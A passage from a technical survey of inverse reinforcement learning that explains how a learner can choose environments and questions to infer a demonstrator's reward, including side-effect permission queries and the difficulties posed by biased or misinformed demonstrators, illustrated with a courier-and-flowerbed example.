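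They tested ED-AIRL on a continuous maze and on three simulated robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer). For the robots, the environments differed in gravity and in the robot's body. The learner could choose from 20 environments and saw 50 demonstrations in total. The table shows how well policies trained on the learned rewards did in ten other environments. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

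| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRL, chosen environments (ED-AIRL) | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| IRL, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| IRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Copying the expert's actions | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Choosing environments helped in the maze and with Swimmer, but not with Hopper or HalfCheetah. Random environments did slightly better on those two tasks, though the differences are no larger than the uncertainty in the scores. With Swimmer, copying the expert beat every kind of IRL and even the expert's own score. Changes in gravity and body shape evidently made little difference to how the robot should swim, so the learner didn't need to work out what the expert wanted.

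Most of the improvement came from using several environments instead of one. Averaged over the four tasks, using random environments raised the score by 14 points, and choosing them with ED-AIRL added another 6. ED-AIRL also takes a lot of computation, because the number of policies the learner has to train grows with the square of the number of rounds. Five rounds took half a day to a full day on one machine, even though the learner considered only a few randomly sampled environments in each round.

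### Unpredictable behaviour and informative behaviour

Another approach is to choose environments for the information they are expected to provide. In *AMBER*, Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues (2024) use information theory to generate new environments, and find that this improves reward learning. Villin and colleagues describe the algorithm in *AMBER* as maximising the entropy of the demonstrator's behaviour, which measures how unpredictable that behaviour is. A courier's choice between two routes has an entropy of 1 bit if both are equally likely, and 0 if the courier is certain to take one of them.

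A learner gains nothing from seeing behaviour it already expected, but behaviour that is hard to predict can also be uninformative, because the unpredictability may have nothing to do with the unknown reward. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one corner of a grid is a "jail" that the demonstrator can never leave. All five actions have the same result there, so the demonstrator picks each a fifth of the time. Fifteen steps in jail have an entropy of about 35 bits, but they reveal nothing about the reward of any other square.

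An earlier rule by Kweon, Hwang and Park starts each demonstration where the demonstrator's actions are expected to have the highest entropy. When Bajgar and colleagues tried it on this grid, every demonstration started in jail.

Bajgar and colleagues use expected information gain instead, which is the average of

log p(τ | r, ξ) − log p(τ | ξ).

Here ξ is the environment, r is a reward drawn from the learner's belief, and τ is a demonstration that someone with that reward might give. The first probability is for a learner who knows the reward, and the second is for the actual learner, who averages over all the rewards it considers possible. The gain is therefore the part of the demonstration's unpredictability that would disappear if the learner knew the reward. In jail, every reward leads to the same behaviour, so the two probabilities are equal and the gain is zero.

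We can compare this score with the others using the flowerbed and the gravel. The last row is for an entropy-regularised courier with λ = 10, the noisiness used in earlier examples.

| Measure | Testing the flowerbed | Testing the gravel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the volume removed | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bayesian regret | 4 | 0.25 |
| Information gain, perfect courier | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information gain, noisy courier | 0.13 bits | 0.0006 bits |

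Information gain, like volume, rates the two tests equally when the courier is perfect. When the courier is noisy, it favours the flowerbed test even more strongly than regret does, because a noisy courier chooses almost at random between a gravel path and a plain one, whatever the gravel is worth to them. Each choice therefore gives very little information about the gravel's value to the courier.

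To estimate the gain, Bajgar and colleagues sample 20 rewards from the learner's belief and simulate two demonstrations for each. They then compare each demonstration's probability under the reward that produced it with its average probability under all 20. They also tried concentrating the simulations on the options that might still turn out to be best, which worked as well as spreading about twice as many simulations evenly.

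The experiments varied only the square where the demonstrator starts, although the method can also choose the dynamics. In the grid with the jail, the learner had to find the penalties for mud, water and lava. Choosing starting squares by information gain reduced the learner's uncertainty faster than choosing them at random, and led to better policies. Another rule, which picks the square whose value is most uncertain, beat random choice at first but later fell behind, because it kept selecting squares where uncertainty would remain whatever the demonstrator did.

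Bajgar and colleagues also compared whole demonstrations with single actions. The learner learned more from a whole demonstration than from a single action in a well-chosen square. But it learned even more from single actions when it could request as many as the demonstration contained and choose the square for each. The better option in practice depends on the demonstrator. A driver, for example, would probably find it easier to drive for a few minutes in a simulator than to say what they would do in dozens of unrelated snapshots.

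### Curvature as information

Villin and colleagues measure information without simulating what the learner would conclude from each possible demonstration. They assume an entropy-regularised demonstrator and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. For each environment, they treat the demonstrator's highest achievable value as a function of the weights. The slope of this function gives the amount of each feature the demonstrator collects, so the function's curvature shows how quickly the demonstrator's behaviour changes with the weights.

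If the curvature is high in some direction, a small change in the reward noticeably alters the behaviour, so a few demonstrations are enough to estimate the reward in that direction. No number of demonstrations will help in directions with zero curvature, which include potential shaping and changes to the reward of places the demonstrator can't reach.

For a single choice between two routes, the curvature is p(1 − p)/λ, where p is the probability of taking the first route. This is largest when p is ½, so the best map is one where the courier is close to indifferent between the routes. A learner searching by bisection looks for the same kind of map.

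High curvature in one direction isn't useful if the learner already has plenty of information in that direction. Villin and colleagues therefore divide the curvature of a candidate environment in each direction by the total curvature of the environments used so far, and call the largest ratio the information gain. This differs from the quantity Bajgar and colleagues calculate.

In the courier example, suppose the learner doesn't know the value of the parcel, x, or of crossing the flowerbed, w, and can watch the courier in ten towns. In nine of them, the only path crosses a flowerbed, so the learner can infer only x + w from whether the courier sets out or stays at the depot. In the tenth, the path avoids the flowerbed, so the learner can infer x. The learner needs to watch the courier in both kinds of town to find w.

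If the learner cycles through the towns, 900 of its first 1,000 observations come from the nine similar towns and 100 from the tenth. Under the rule of Villin and colleagues, the gain from any of the nine is 1 divided by the number of observations from all nine, and the gain from the tenth is 1 divided by the number from the tenth alone. The learner therefore alternates between the nine similar towns and the tenth, and gets 500 observations from the nine combined and 500 from the tenth.

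With x = 40, w = −5.5 and λ = 10, this reduces the standard error in w from 4.9 to 2.7. A learner who cycled through the towns would need about 3,300 observations to do as well. Adding ninety more towns like the first nine would make cycling much worse but would not affect a learner who followed the rule.

### A warm-up and an active phase

The curvature depends on the demonstrator's reward, which the learner doesn't know at the start. Villin and colleagues therefore divide the learning into two phases. During a warm-up, the learner cycles through all the environments until it has a reasonable estimate of the reward. In the active phase, it repeats three steps:

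1. It calculates the curvature of every environment as if its current estimate were correct.
2. It watches the demonstrator in the environment with the largest information gain.
3. It estimates the reward again from all the demonstrations.

Villin and colleagues prove that, if the warm-up takes at most half of the n rounds, the learner's worst loss in any available environment falls in proportion to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound grows with the number of directions of the reward that the environments can reveal, but not with the number of environments, which affects only the length of the warm-up.

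The active phase also takes less computation than ED-AIRL. The learner already computes the best policy in each environment to estimate the reward, and it can reuse those policies to calculate the curvature. At round k, ED-AIRL has to train a number of policies proportional to k times the number of environments.

If the demonstrator isn't available for repeated rounds, the learner can choose the whole sequence of environments in advance by calculating the curvature for a demonstrator with no preferences. Villin and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for this version, which still doesn't grow with the number of environments.

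Villin and colleagues also compared several ways of choosing the next environment in their experiments with sets of ten environments. The table gives the learner's worst loss across a thousand new environments after 100 demonstrations. The regret rule is the one used in Kleine Buening and colleagues' method.

| Way of choosing | All pairs about equally different | Some pairs much more different than others |
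|---|---|---|
| Information gain, no warm-up | 0.0286 | 0.1263 |
| Information gain after a warm-up | 0.0293 | 0.1363 |
| Regret rule | 0.0332 | 0.1652 |
| Cycling | 0.0315 | 0.1959 |

When the environments all differed from one another by about the same amount, the method chose each of them almost equally often, so it did little better than cycling through them. When the differences were uneven, it favoured environments that were similar to many others, because they reveal a lot about the others, and the environment least like the rest, because only that environment can reveal what is special about it. When all ten environments revealed the same things, choosing between them gave no advantage.

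The learner did best without the warm-up that the proof requires. Villin and colleagues suggest that the active rule may not need a warm-up because it already starts with environments that reveal something new. Their formula for the warm-up's length depends on the unknown reward, so they set the length to a third of the demonstrations.

The method made the most difference in a test with 100 random 49-square mazes. The demonstrator got a reward for reaching one of three goals and waiting there. Without a warm-up, the method reduced the worst loss as much with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. With a warm-up, the method caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Cycling is at a particular disadvantage here because it visits each maze only once in 100 demonstrations, however little that maze reveals.

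### Can an unsolvable maze be useful?

In some of the random mazes, walls cut the demonstrator off from every goal, and Villin and colleagues' method often chose these mazes. Two years earlier, Kleine Buening and colleagues had criticised random obstacles partly because they can create unsolvable mazes that "yield no information at all". Victor Villin and Christos Dimitrakakis worked on both papers.

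Whether such a maze is informative depends on how the demonstrator chooses between equally good options. Suppose walls confine the demonstrator to two plain squares, A and B, that it values equally, and at each step it can stay or move to the other square.

| Demonstrator | Behaviour | What the learner can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy-regularised | Takes each option half the time | A and B are worth about the same |
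| Perfect, chooses at random between equal options | Moves back and forth irregularly | A and B are worth exactly the same, once it has moved in both directions |
| Perfect, chooses between equal options by habit | May stay in A forever | A is worth at least as much as B, and perhaps far more |

Villin and colleagues assume the first kind. If the goals are out of reach but the maze is otherwise open, their demonstrator wanders evenly, which shows that no square it can reach is worth more than any other. This needn't take much data, since about 22 choices were enough in the gardener example to tell a frequency of 71.1% from an even 50%.

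With the third kind of demonstrator, the learner can't tell whether A is special. It might conclude that A is a goal, particularly if it favours rewards that make the observed behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. Villin and colleagues say that their framework doesn't cover perfect demonstrators, because it uses noisy choices to infer how strong a preference is.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also assumed a noisy demonstrator in their maze experiment, and noted that it chooses evenly between equally good actions. Under their model, then, an open maze without a reachable goal provides some information, because the demonstrator would tend to go to a goal if one were within reach. Their statement is too strong for such mazes, but it holds when obstacles trap the demonstrator on a single square. One of the 20 environments in their continuous maze task disabled the agent altogether,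 and ED-AIRL consistently avoided it.

Even the disabled agent would be informative if rewards could depend on actions. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the state, so the actions an agent tries while stuck reveal nothing about its reward. Villin and colleagues also allow rewards for actions. In that case, if a stuck agent tries every action equally often, the learner can rule out that it values any of them for its own sake.

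The noise level helps explain why the method chose unsolvable mazes so often. Villin and colleagues set λ to 0.05, and the goals were worth up to 1 per step. At that level, a demonstrator chooses an option that is better by 0.5 with odds of about 22,000 to 1. By the formula for two routes, the curvature is then more than 5,000 times smaller than for an indifferent demonstrator. A demonstrator that can reach a goal nearly always heads for it, so its behaviour gives almost no information about small differences between plain squares. Even a slight preference for one of those squares would show if every goal were out of reach.

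The two papers also calculate losses differently. Under an ordinary reward, no policy can lose anything in a maze where all the reachable squares are worth the same, so the regret rule gives such a maze a score of zero once the learner knows the squares are equal. An entropy-regularised demonstrator behaves as if it got a small bonus for varying its actions, and Villin and colleagues include this bonus when they calculate losses. As a result, a policy that wrongly favours one plain square over another loses something even in an unsolvable maze.

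The number of demonstrations available to the learner also matters. In the lava experiment, the learner had three mazes in which to find three goals, so using one maze to learn where the goals were not would have been a poor choice. A learner with a hundred demonstrations can more easily spare one for this.

Using an unsolvable maze with a person would be riskier. Someone who realised they couldn't reach a goal might stop walking. A learner whose model predicted evenly spread wandering would then infer that the person liked the square where they stopped.

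## Asking about side effects without changing the environment

A learner who can't have a new path built can still ask the courier a question. Researchers have studied four main kinds:

- **What would you do in this state?** The courier names an action, such as setting out from the depot.
- **Show me a run from this starting point.** The courier makes a whole trip while the learner watches.
- **Which of these two outcomes is better?** The courier compares two descriptions, and doesn't have to be able to bring about either.
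- **May I change this feature of the world?** The courier says whether somebody working for them may flatten the flowers.

### Asking for single actions

In *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009), the learner chooses which state to ask about. It keeps a sample of plausible reward functions and calculates how often the demonstrator would take each action under each one. It then asks about the state where these predictions are most spread out. To measure the spread, it sorts the predicted frequencies into equal intervals between 0 and 1 and calculates their entropy.

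In their simplest example, the demonstrator moves left or right along 21 points between −1 and 1 and wants to be near 0.15. The learner first saw what the demonstrator did at the three points nearest each end. It then asked about 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, a sequence roughly like the bisection used to find the courier's w.

Choosing which questions to ask gave the same accuracy as asking random ones, with about a third as many answers, on a grid of 225 squares where only the goal's position was unknown. It had no apparent advantage on a grid of 100 squares, each with its own unrelated reward, because an answer about one square reveals little about the others, so no question is much better than another. Choosing questions should therefore help more with side effects that recur, such as flowerbeds that all have the same weight.

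Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that this rule can waste questions on states where the learner already knows the best action. In their example, one action is worth either 5 or 7 and the alternative is worth 1. These numbers don't quite fit the original rule, because the demonstrator would take the better action over 99.9% of the time in both cases, and the rule would treat those frequencies as the same unless it used about 3,000 intervals. The objection does hold for smaller differences. With the same noise, the demonstrator takes the better action 60% of the time if it is worth 0.2 more than the alternative, and 88% of the time if it is worth 1 more. The learner might therefore ask which difference is correct, even though the best action is the same.

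The question is still useful to a learner who wants to predict which detours the courier would take, because that depends on how strong the preference is.

### Asking for whole runs

A whole run can reveal several choices at once. Suppose a demonstrator comes to two forks in turn. The right branch earns 2 at the first fork and 10 at the second, the wrong branch loses the same amount, and the learner doesn't know which branch is right at either. With a discount factor of 0.9 and trips equally likely to start at either fork, a learner who guesses earns 10.5 less on average than one who knows both right branches. Asking about the first fork reduces this gap to 9.5, and asking about the second reduces it to 1.

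Bajgar and colleagues use this example against an earlier rule by Brown, Cui and Niekum, which is to ask about the starting point with the greatest risk of loss. Here that is the first fork, because a trip from there passes both forks. The objection applies only to questions about single actions, since a run from the first fork would show the choice made at each fork.

Their own method, PAC-EIG, aims for a policy that is "probably approximately correct". This means that, according to the learner's belief, the policy has a probability of at most δ of losing ε or more. The learner repeats three steps:

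1. In each state, it provisionally adopts the action most likely to be best.
2. It compares this action with every alternative. The adopted action is "correct" if the alternative is no better, "approximately correct" if the alternative is better by less than (1 − γ)ε, and "not correct" otherwise. The learner doesn't know which label applies, but its belief gives each a probability.
3. It requests a run from the starting point that it expects to reveal most about these labels.

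Bajgar and colleagues prove that, until the learner reaches its target, there is always a state where one more answer provides an expected information gain of at least

δ(1 − e^(−(1−γ)ε/λ))² / (4A²(A − 1)³S),

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and λ is the demonstrator's noisiness. The reason is that in some state the adopted action has a fair chance of being best and also some chance of being clearly wrong, and the demonstrator would behave differently in the two cases. The learner's uncertainty about the labels is finite, so it must eventually reach the target.

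The guarantee is very loose. For 100 squares, four actions, γ = 0.9, λ = 0.25 and ε = δ = 0.1, it allows about 1.5 trillion questions. In an experiment on a random grid of 100 squares with the same λ, a version that gives more weight to states the learner expects to visit met the same target within 50 questions. The theorem is still useful because it rules out getting stuck, as the earlier rule did when it started every demonstration in the jail. When that rule chooses single states, it can also keep asking about a state where the task has already ended and actions have no effect.

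These calculations require a belief about the value of every action, which is hard to compute outside small grids. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network to estimate these values and the uncertainty in those estimates. Their method, QVIRL, calculates the reward for an action by subtracting the discounted value of the best next action from the action's value. This avoids computing values from rewards, which would require solving the whole planning problem.

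They tested QVIRL on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The learner started with one expert run, then repeatedly chose one of 100 candidate starting points and saw ten steps of expert play from there. Over ten repetitions, choosing by information gain or by Brown and colleagues' rule did substantially better than choosing at random. QVIRL could not be compared with an exact method in this game, but it nearly matched one in small grids.

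### What questions about actions leave open

However well a learner chooses its questions about actions, it can't find out whether the reward includes potential shaping, such as points moved from the chest to the key. Suppose it asks about every state as often as it likes, until it knows the demonstrator's whole policy. Runs would add nothing, because their probabilities depend only on the policy and the dynamics, and the learner already knows both. If R and R′ differ only by potential shaping, they lead to the same policy, so every possible answer is equally likely under both. By Bayes' rule,

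P(R | answers) / P(R′ | answers) = P(R) / P(R′).

The learner therefore ends with the same odds between R and R′ as it started with. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, anything calculated from the policy leaves at least as much ambiguity about the reward as the policy does. QVIRL produces a belief about the reward, but only its initial assumptions can make one of two such rewards more probable than the other.

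In the original town, the courier can only choose whether to leave the depot, so asking about actions reveals no more about w than watching the courier does.

The courier can't abandon the parcel just beyond the flowerbed, so a learner that asks whether it would abandon the parcel or carry on if placed there is describing a different environment.

### Comparing imagined outcomes

Comparisons can reveal potential shaping if the learner asks about stretches of behavior that stop in different states. Shaping with potential Φ changes the total reward for a stretch of n steps from state s to state s′ by γⁿΦ(s′) − Φ(s). For complete trips from the same start, this change is always −Φ(s), so comparing them can't reveal the shaping.

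For example, going from the hall to the opened chest is worth 9 whether the reward is for the chest or for the key. If the story ends as soon as the person has the key, it is worth 0 to somebody who wants only the chest and 9 to somebody who wants the key. The learner could therefore ask, "If the chest were gone for good, would you rather have the key or stay in the hall without it?" If the question didn't mention that the chest was gone, people would imagine going on to open it, and the learner would wrongly conclude that they wanted the key for its own sake.

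In the courier example, the learner can describe detours instead of building them. It first asks whether the courier would rather leave the flowers intact if the parcel arrives after ten steps either way. The courier says yes, so w is negative. The learner then asks about detours of 8, 4, 6 and 5 extra steps, and truthful answers narrow w to between −6 and −5, as five real maps did.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a finding that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons when people choose very reliably, and less informative otherwise. But a courier can't demonstrate a choice that the town doesn't offer, however reliably they choose.

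### Asking permission

Sometimes a robot only needs to know which side effects its user will allow. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, sort the features of the world into those the robot may change, those it must not change and those it doesn't know about. The robot leaves unknown features alone until the user says it may change them. The method assumes the robot already has at least one plan that leaves them alone, and looks for questions whose answers could lead to a better plan.

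The method first finds out which features matter. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch in an office with a carpet, three boxes and three doors. If the robot is allowed to change anything, its best plan is to cross the carpet, so the carpet matters. The robot then supposes that the carpet is off limits and plans again. This time it would move a box and open a door, so those matter too. It keeps ruling out combinations of the features found so far until its plans involve no new ones. The third box and the outside door never appear in any plan, so the robot never needs to ask about them. In this example, the method could skip 11 of the 16 combinations of the four relevant features, because an earlier plan already covered them.

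The robot may still have too many relevant features to ask about. If it can ask about k of them, it scores each possible set of questions Q by its maximum regret,

max over π′ of [V(π′) − V(the best plan if the user allows only the features in Q that π′ changes)],

where π′ is any of the plans it found that changes at most k unknown features. It asks the set with the lowest score.

Suppose a delivery robot has a safe route and can ask about two features. Crossing a flowerbed would save 9 steps, crossing both the flowerbed and the lawn behind it would save 10, and cutting through a neighbour's yard would save 8.

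| Features the robot asks about | Worst case | Steps it fails to save |
|---|---|---|
| Flowerbed and lawn | Only the yard was allowed | 8 |
| Flowerbed and yard | The flowerbed and lawn were allowed | 1 |
| Lawn and yard | The flowerbed and lawn were allowed | 10 |

The robot should ask about the flowerbed and the yard, even though the fastest plan uses the flowerbed and the lawn. A greedy method that starts with the features of the best plan would miss this pair.

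Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a small grid with ten carpets that the user might want to keep clean. Their method always found a set of questions with the lowest possible maximum regret, and was faster than an exhaustive search. The greedy method was often as good when the robot could ask only a few questions. Their method's advantage was largest when there were many more relevant carpets than questions. Shortcuts in the search can make the questions less useful but can't make the robot unsafe, because the robot still changes only what the user has allowed.

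Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, consider a robot that starts with no plan it knows to be safe. It asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. Suppose it has two routes. Both pass through a gate, then one crosses a flowerbed and the other a lawn. The user allows the gate with probability 0.5, and the flowerbed and lawn with probability 0.6 each. If the robot picks the most promising route and starts with the feature most likely to be allowed, it needs 2.24 questions on average. Asking about the gate first takes 1.7, because a refusal rules out both routes. Their method favours questions like this, whose answers could rule out many plans or remove many obstacles to a safe one. In grids with up to 14 carpets, it needed close to the fewest possible questions.

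The answers show only whether the user allows a side effect. If the courier with w = −5.5 says yes, the robot will trample the flowers even to save one step, which is worse for the courier by 4.5 than the detour. If the courier says no, the robot will take even a 20-step detour, which is worse by 14.5 than going through. A courier who loves seeing flowers flattened gives the same yes as one who doesn't care, so the robot will never go out of its way to flatten any.

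Later methods collect more detailed feedback. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets a robot choose where to ask and in what format, including approvals, corrections, rankings and demonstrations. The choice depends partly on how much effort each format requires and how likely the person is to respond. Some formats also record whether a side effect is mild or severe. In the ranking format, however, when two actions are equally safe, the person picks one at random and the robot marks the other as unacceptable, even though the person has no objection to it.

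An answer can also go out of date. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) found that agents that asked questions only before acting stopped asking once they had confident notes about a user. When the user's preferences later changed, these agents rarely asked for clarification, even though they were systematically wrong. Agents that also received corrections after acting adapted quickly.

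### Showing designers where a reward fails

People can also state their preferences by writing a reward function. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a final instruction. The learner assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they have looked at, so the probability of a written reward rises exponentially with the true reward of that behaviour.

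Suppose a designer sets a reward of 40 for the parcel, −1 for each step and nothing for the flowers. In the one-path town, a robot with this reward does exactly what the courier wants. The learner infers only that the reward works in that town. It then searches for a simulated environment that would narrow down the true reward, such as a map with a short detour. The designer watches the robot trample the flowers on screen, realises that the reward is wrong and revises it, without anyone having to build the detour.

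He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane, with a reward of six weighted features. Fourteen robotics experts, all from He and Dragan's own institution, revised their rewards over four rounds. The rewards they wrote for the learner's chosen scenes led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, in new scenes than the rewards they wrote for random scenes or for the most crowded ones. The chosen scenes often looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. In others, it narrowly avoided a collision, which a count of crashes would have missed.

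Designers can revise one reward to suit every scene or write a separate reward for each. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) found that writing separate rewards took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret when the robot combined them. Either way, the learner needs a simulator and a realistic range of scenes, because the designer won't see the robot trample a flowerbed if the simulator has none.

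### When words and actions disagree

Comparisons, permissions and written rewards rely on people describing their preferences accurately. Suppose the courier's choices still fit w = −5.5, but the courier says they would walk 9 extra steps to spare the flowers, though not 10. The learner concludes that w is between −10 and −9. Watching the courier in the one-path town won't reveal the mistake, and if the courier's answers are consistent, neither will more questions of the same kind. A robot that relies on these answers will walk 9 extra steps to avoid the flowerbed, which is 3.5 worse for the courier than walking through it.

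One real detour of 7 steps would expose the disagreement, because the courier's answers predict that they will take it but their actual preferences predict that they won't. The learner can also use the answers to decide which detours to build. If the courier says they would take a detour of 5 steps but not 6, the learner can check this with only two real detours, one of each length. Finding the range from scratch took five maps.

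If the courier's words and actions conflict, the learner has to decide which to use. To predict the courier's next walk, it should use the choices they made on real paths. If a robot will do the walking, the learner may do better to use the courier's words, because the courier's fatigue no longer matters and they might sincerely want the robot to walk further to spare the flowers than they would themselves.

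## Demonstrators who err, change or perform for the watcher

A learner can combine what it sees in several environments only if the demonstrator understands each one, wants the same things in all of them and acts as if nobody were watching. When one of these assumptions fails, watching more can leave the learner further from the truth than it was at the start.

### A detour nobody mentioned

Suppose the town builds a path around the flowerbed that is exactly as long as the old one, but nobody tells the courier. A courier with w = −5.5 would use the new path if they knew about it, but this one keeps crossing the bed. A learner who assumes that the courier knows the map concludes that w is at least 0.

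The learner continues its search by moving the flowerbed 8, 4, 2 and then 1 step off the route. The courier walks the usual path every time, which looks like refusing to detour to trample flowers. After five maps, the learner is sure that w is between 0 and 1. Its best guess was 0, the middle of the range, before the search and is now 0.5, so its error has grown from 5.5 to 6. The learner can't detect this error from the data, because the five choices are consistent with one another.

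The learner could try to infer what the courier believes as well as what they want. If a detour adds 3 steps and the courier thinks it adds m, they cross the flowerbed whenever w + m is above zero. A courier with w = −2 who knows the detour adds 3 steps would cross, and so would a courier with w = −5.5 who thinks it adds 6.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the reward and the demonstrator's believed dynamics together. They look for the combination with the highest average of

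log(probability of the demonstrator's action) + k × log(probability of the next state under the believed dynamics).

The first term favours combinations that explain the choices. The second favours beliefs that match what happened, and k represents how much the learner trusts the demonstrator to understand the environment. Wei and colleagues explain that without the second term, a learner can't tell a high reward from falsely optimistic beliefs. They add that the term only partly solves this problem. It would hardly help with the courier, because it checks beliefs against moves in the demonstrations, and the courier has never walked the detour.

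A simpler remedy is to test the courier's knowledge where their preferences are not in doubt. The learner can send them on an errand without flowers, where a new path is shorter than the old one. If the courier takes the longer path, they probably don't know about the shorter one. The learner could also walk the courier along each new path first, just as psychologists had to let rats eat the pellets while less hungry.

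An apparent mistake can also come from the learner's ignorance. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists often treat seemingly random choices as optimal responses to things the observer can't see. For example, the courier may know about the detour but avoid it because it floods.

### Any reward fits some way of choosing

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies a learner who knows nothing about how the demonstrator turns wishes into actions. The paper calls this process a planner, p, which takes a reward function R and produces a policy. The learner has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) equals the observed policy. Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because a planner can ignore the reward and still produce the observed policy.

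The following explanations all fit the courier's choices.

| What the courier wants | How the courier chooses |
|---|---|
| Parcel 40, each step −1, flowerbed −5.5 | Takes the best route |
| Parcel −40, each step 1, flowerbed 5.5 | Takes the worst route |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule |
| To make exactly the choices they make | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The second explanation adds only two minus signs to the first, so it is about as simple. The last two can be built from the policy with very little extra code. This makes them close to the simplest possible, because any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy.

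For a real person, a sensible explanation is probably longer because it has to describe their biases, including, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. Their formal results also assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could always invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest.

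Adding more environments doesn't remove the problem. Like the first row, the fixed rule in the third row can stay short however many maps there are, because it could be "do what someone with w = −5.5 would do if they chose well". The second row also makes the same predictions as the first on every possible map.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a very strong hand and calls. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but Bob has been betting as if he had it. Alice may want to win the money and think the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his confidence means he has the better hand. We could find out by showing her Bob's cards and seeing whether she still calls. This works because we assume that Alice would use the information to get what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, and argue that observation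 alone can't supply it.

With an assumption like this, more demonstrations become useful again. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers experts who share a reward and act well, but discount future rewards at different, unknown rates. In every domain tested with the full set of experts, only the true discount factors fitted the demonstrations. In a small example with two experts, every pair of discount factors fitted the demonstrations under some reward, and about 40% of those rewards worked badly in new tasks.

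The patient and impatient garden lovers from earlier, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.25, show how this happens. A learner who thinks the impatient one has a discount factor of 0.5 infers that the garden is worth 1.6 instead of 1, and that choosing to go there has a reward of −0.56. This inferred reward fits the behaviour of both as well as the true reward does.

### Learning how someone chooses

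A learner can avoid assuming a planner by studying behaviour in tasks where it already knows the reward. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. The network predicts the reward behind new behaviour without an explicit model of how people choose. The researchers prove that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, this method makes the best possible use of the behaviour. The people it learns from must behave the same way during training as later, but they can be arbitrarily bad at the task.

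This method still needs the right rewards for its training examples. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that experimenters who inferred those rewards by watching or questioning people would be relying on assumptions about those people's biases. If the assumptions were wrong, they might never notice. Paying people for a simple task makes the reward less uncertain, but doesn't guarantee that they will approach a delivery as they approached that task.

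Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, look for the tasks that reveal the most about how many steps ahead a person plans and how much they can remember. They use a game in which the player chooses a path down a branching tree. Each point on the tree hides a gain or loss of 2 or 4, and the player can pay 1 to reveal it before choosing. The learner already knows the rewards, so it only has to infer the player's limits on planning and memory.

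The players were simulations that planned one, two or three steps ahead and remembered either the last two or the last five values they had revealed. In a tree with two levels, all six kinds of player behaved alike, so the learner could only guess and was right 17% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 65% with three levels, 80% with four and 88% with five. Deeper trees also took more clicks, so a three-level tree often gave the most information per click. Dubey and colleagues conclude that no single tree is best for every purpose.

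A learner could use a game like this to measure the courier's foresight, then account for it when interpreting the courier's routes. But Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that people's strategic reasoning varies with the setting. Someone who plans two steps ahead in an unfamiliar game may plan much further on streets they walk every day.

### Informative mistakes and wrong models

If the learner knows how someone errs, the errors can be useful. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers who had to merge into another lane, with four possible reward functions that differed in how much the driver valued speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. A learner who knew how far ahead the driver planned gained about 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify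 the reward function when it watched the three-step driver, and almost nothing when it watched the seven-step driver.

They also tested eight kinds of bias, including optimism, impatience and random error, in 20 random environments. For every kind except one, which distorted the sizes of gains and losses, some strength of bias made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did, provided the learner knew the kind and strength. The simulations show that a rational demonstrator isn't always the best one to learn from, but they don't show that real people's biases are at strengths that help the learner.

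Using the wrong model of a demonstrator's bias can do more harm than the bias itself. When Chan and colleagues treated biased demonstrators as merely noisy, the learner sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs, as happened with the uninformed courier. One of their simulated agents took a small reward because it didn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A learner that thought the agent had seen both would infer that the larger reward wasn't worth much more. The learner often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength wrong.

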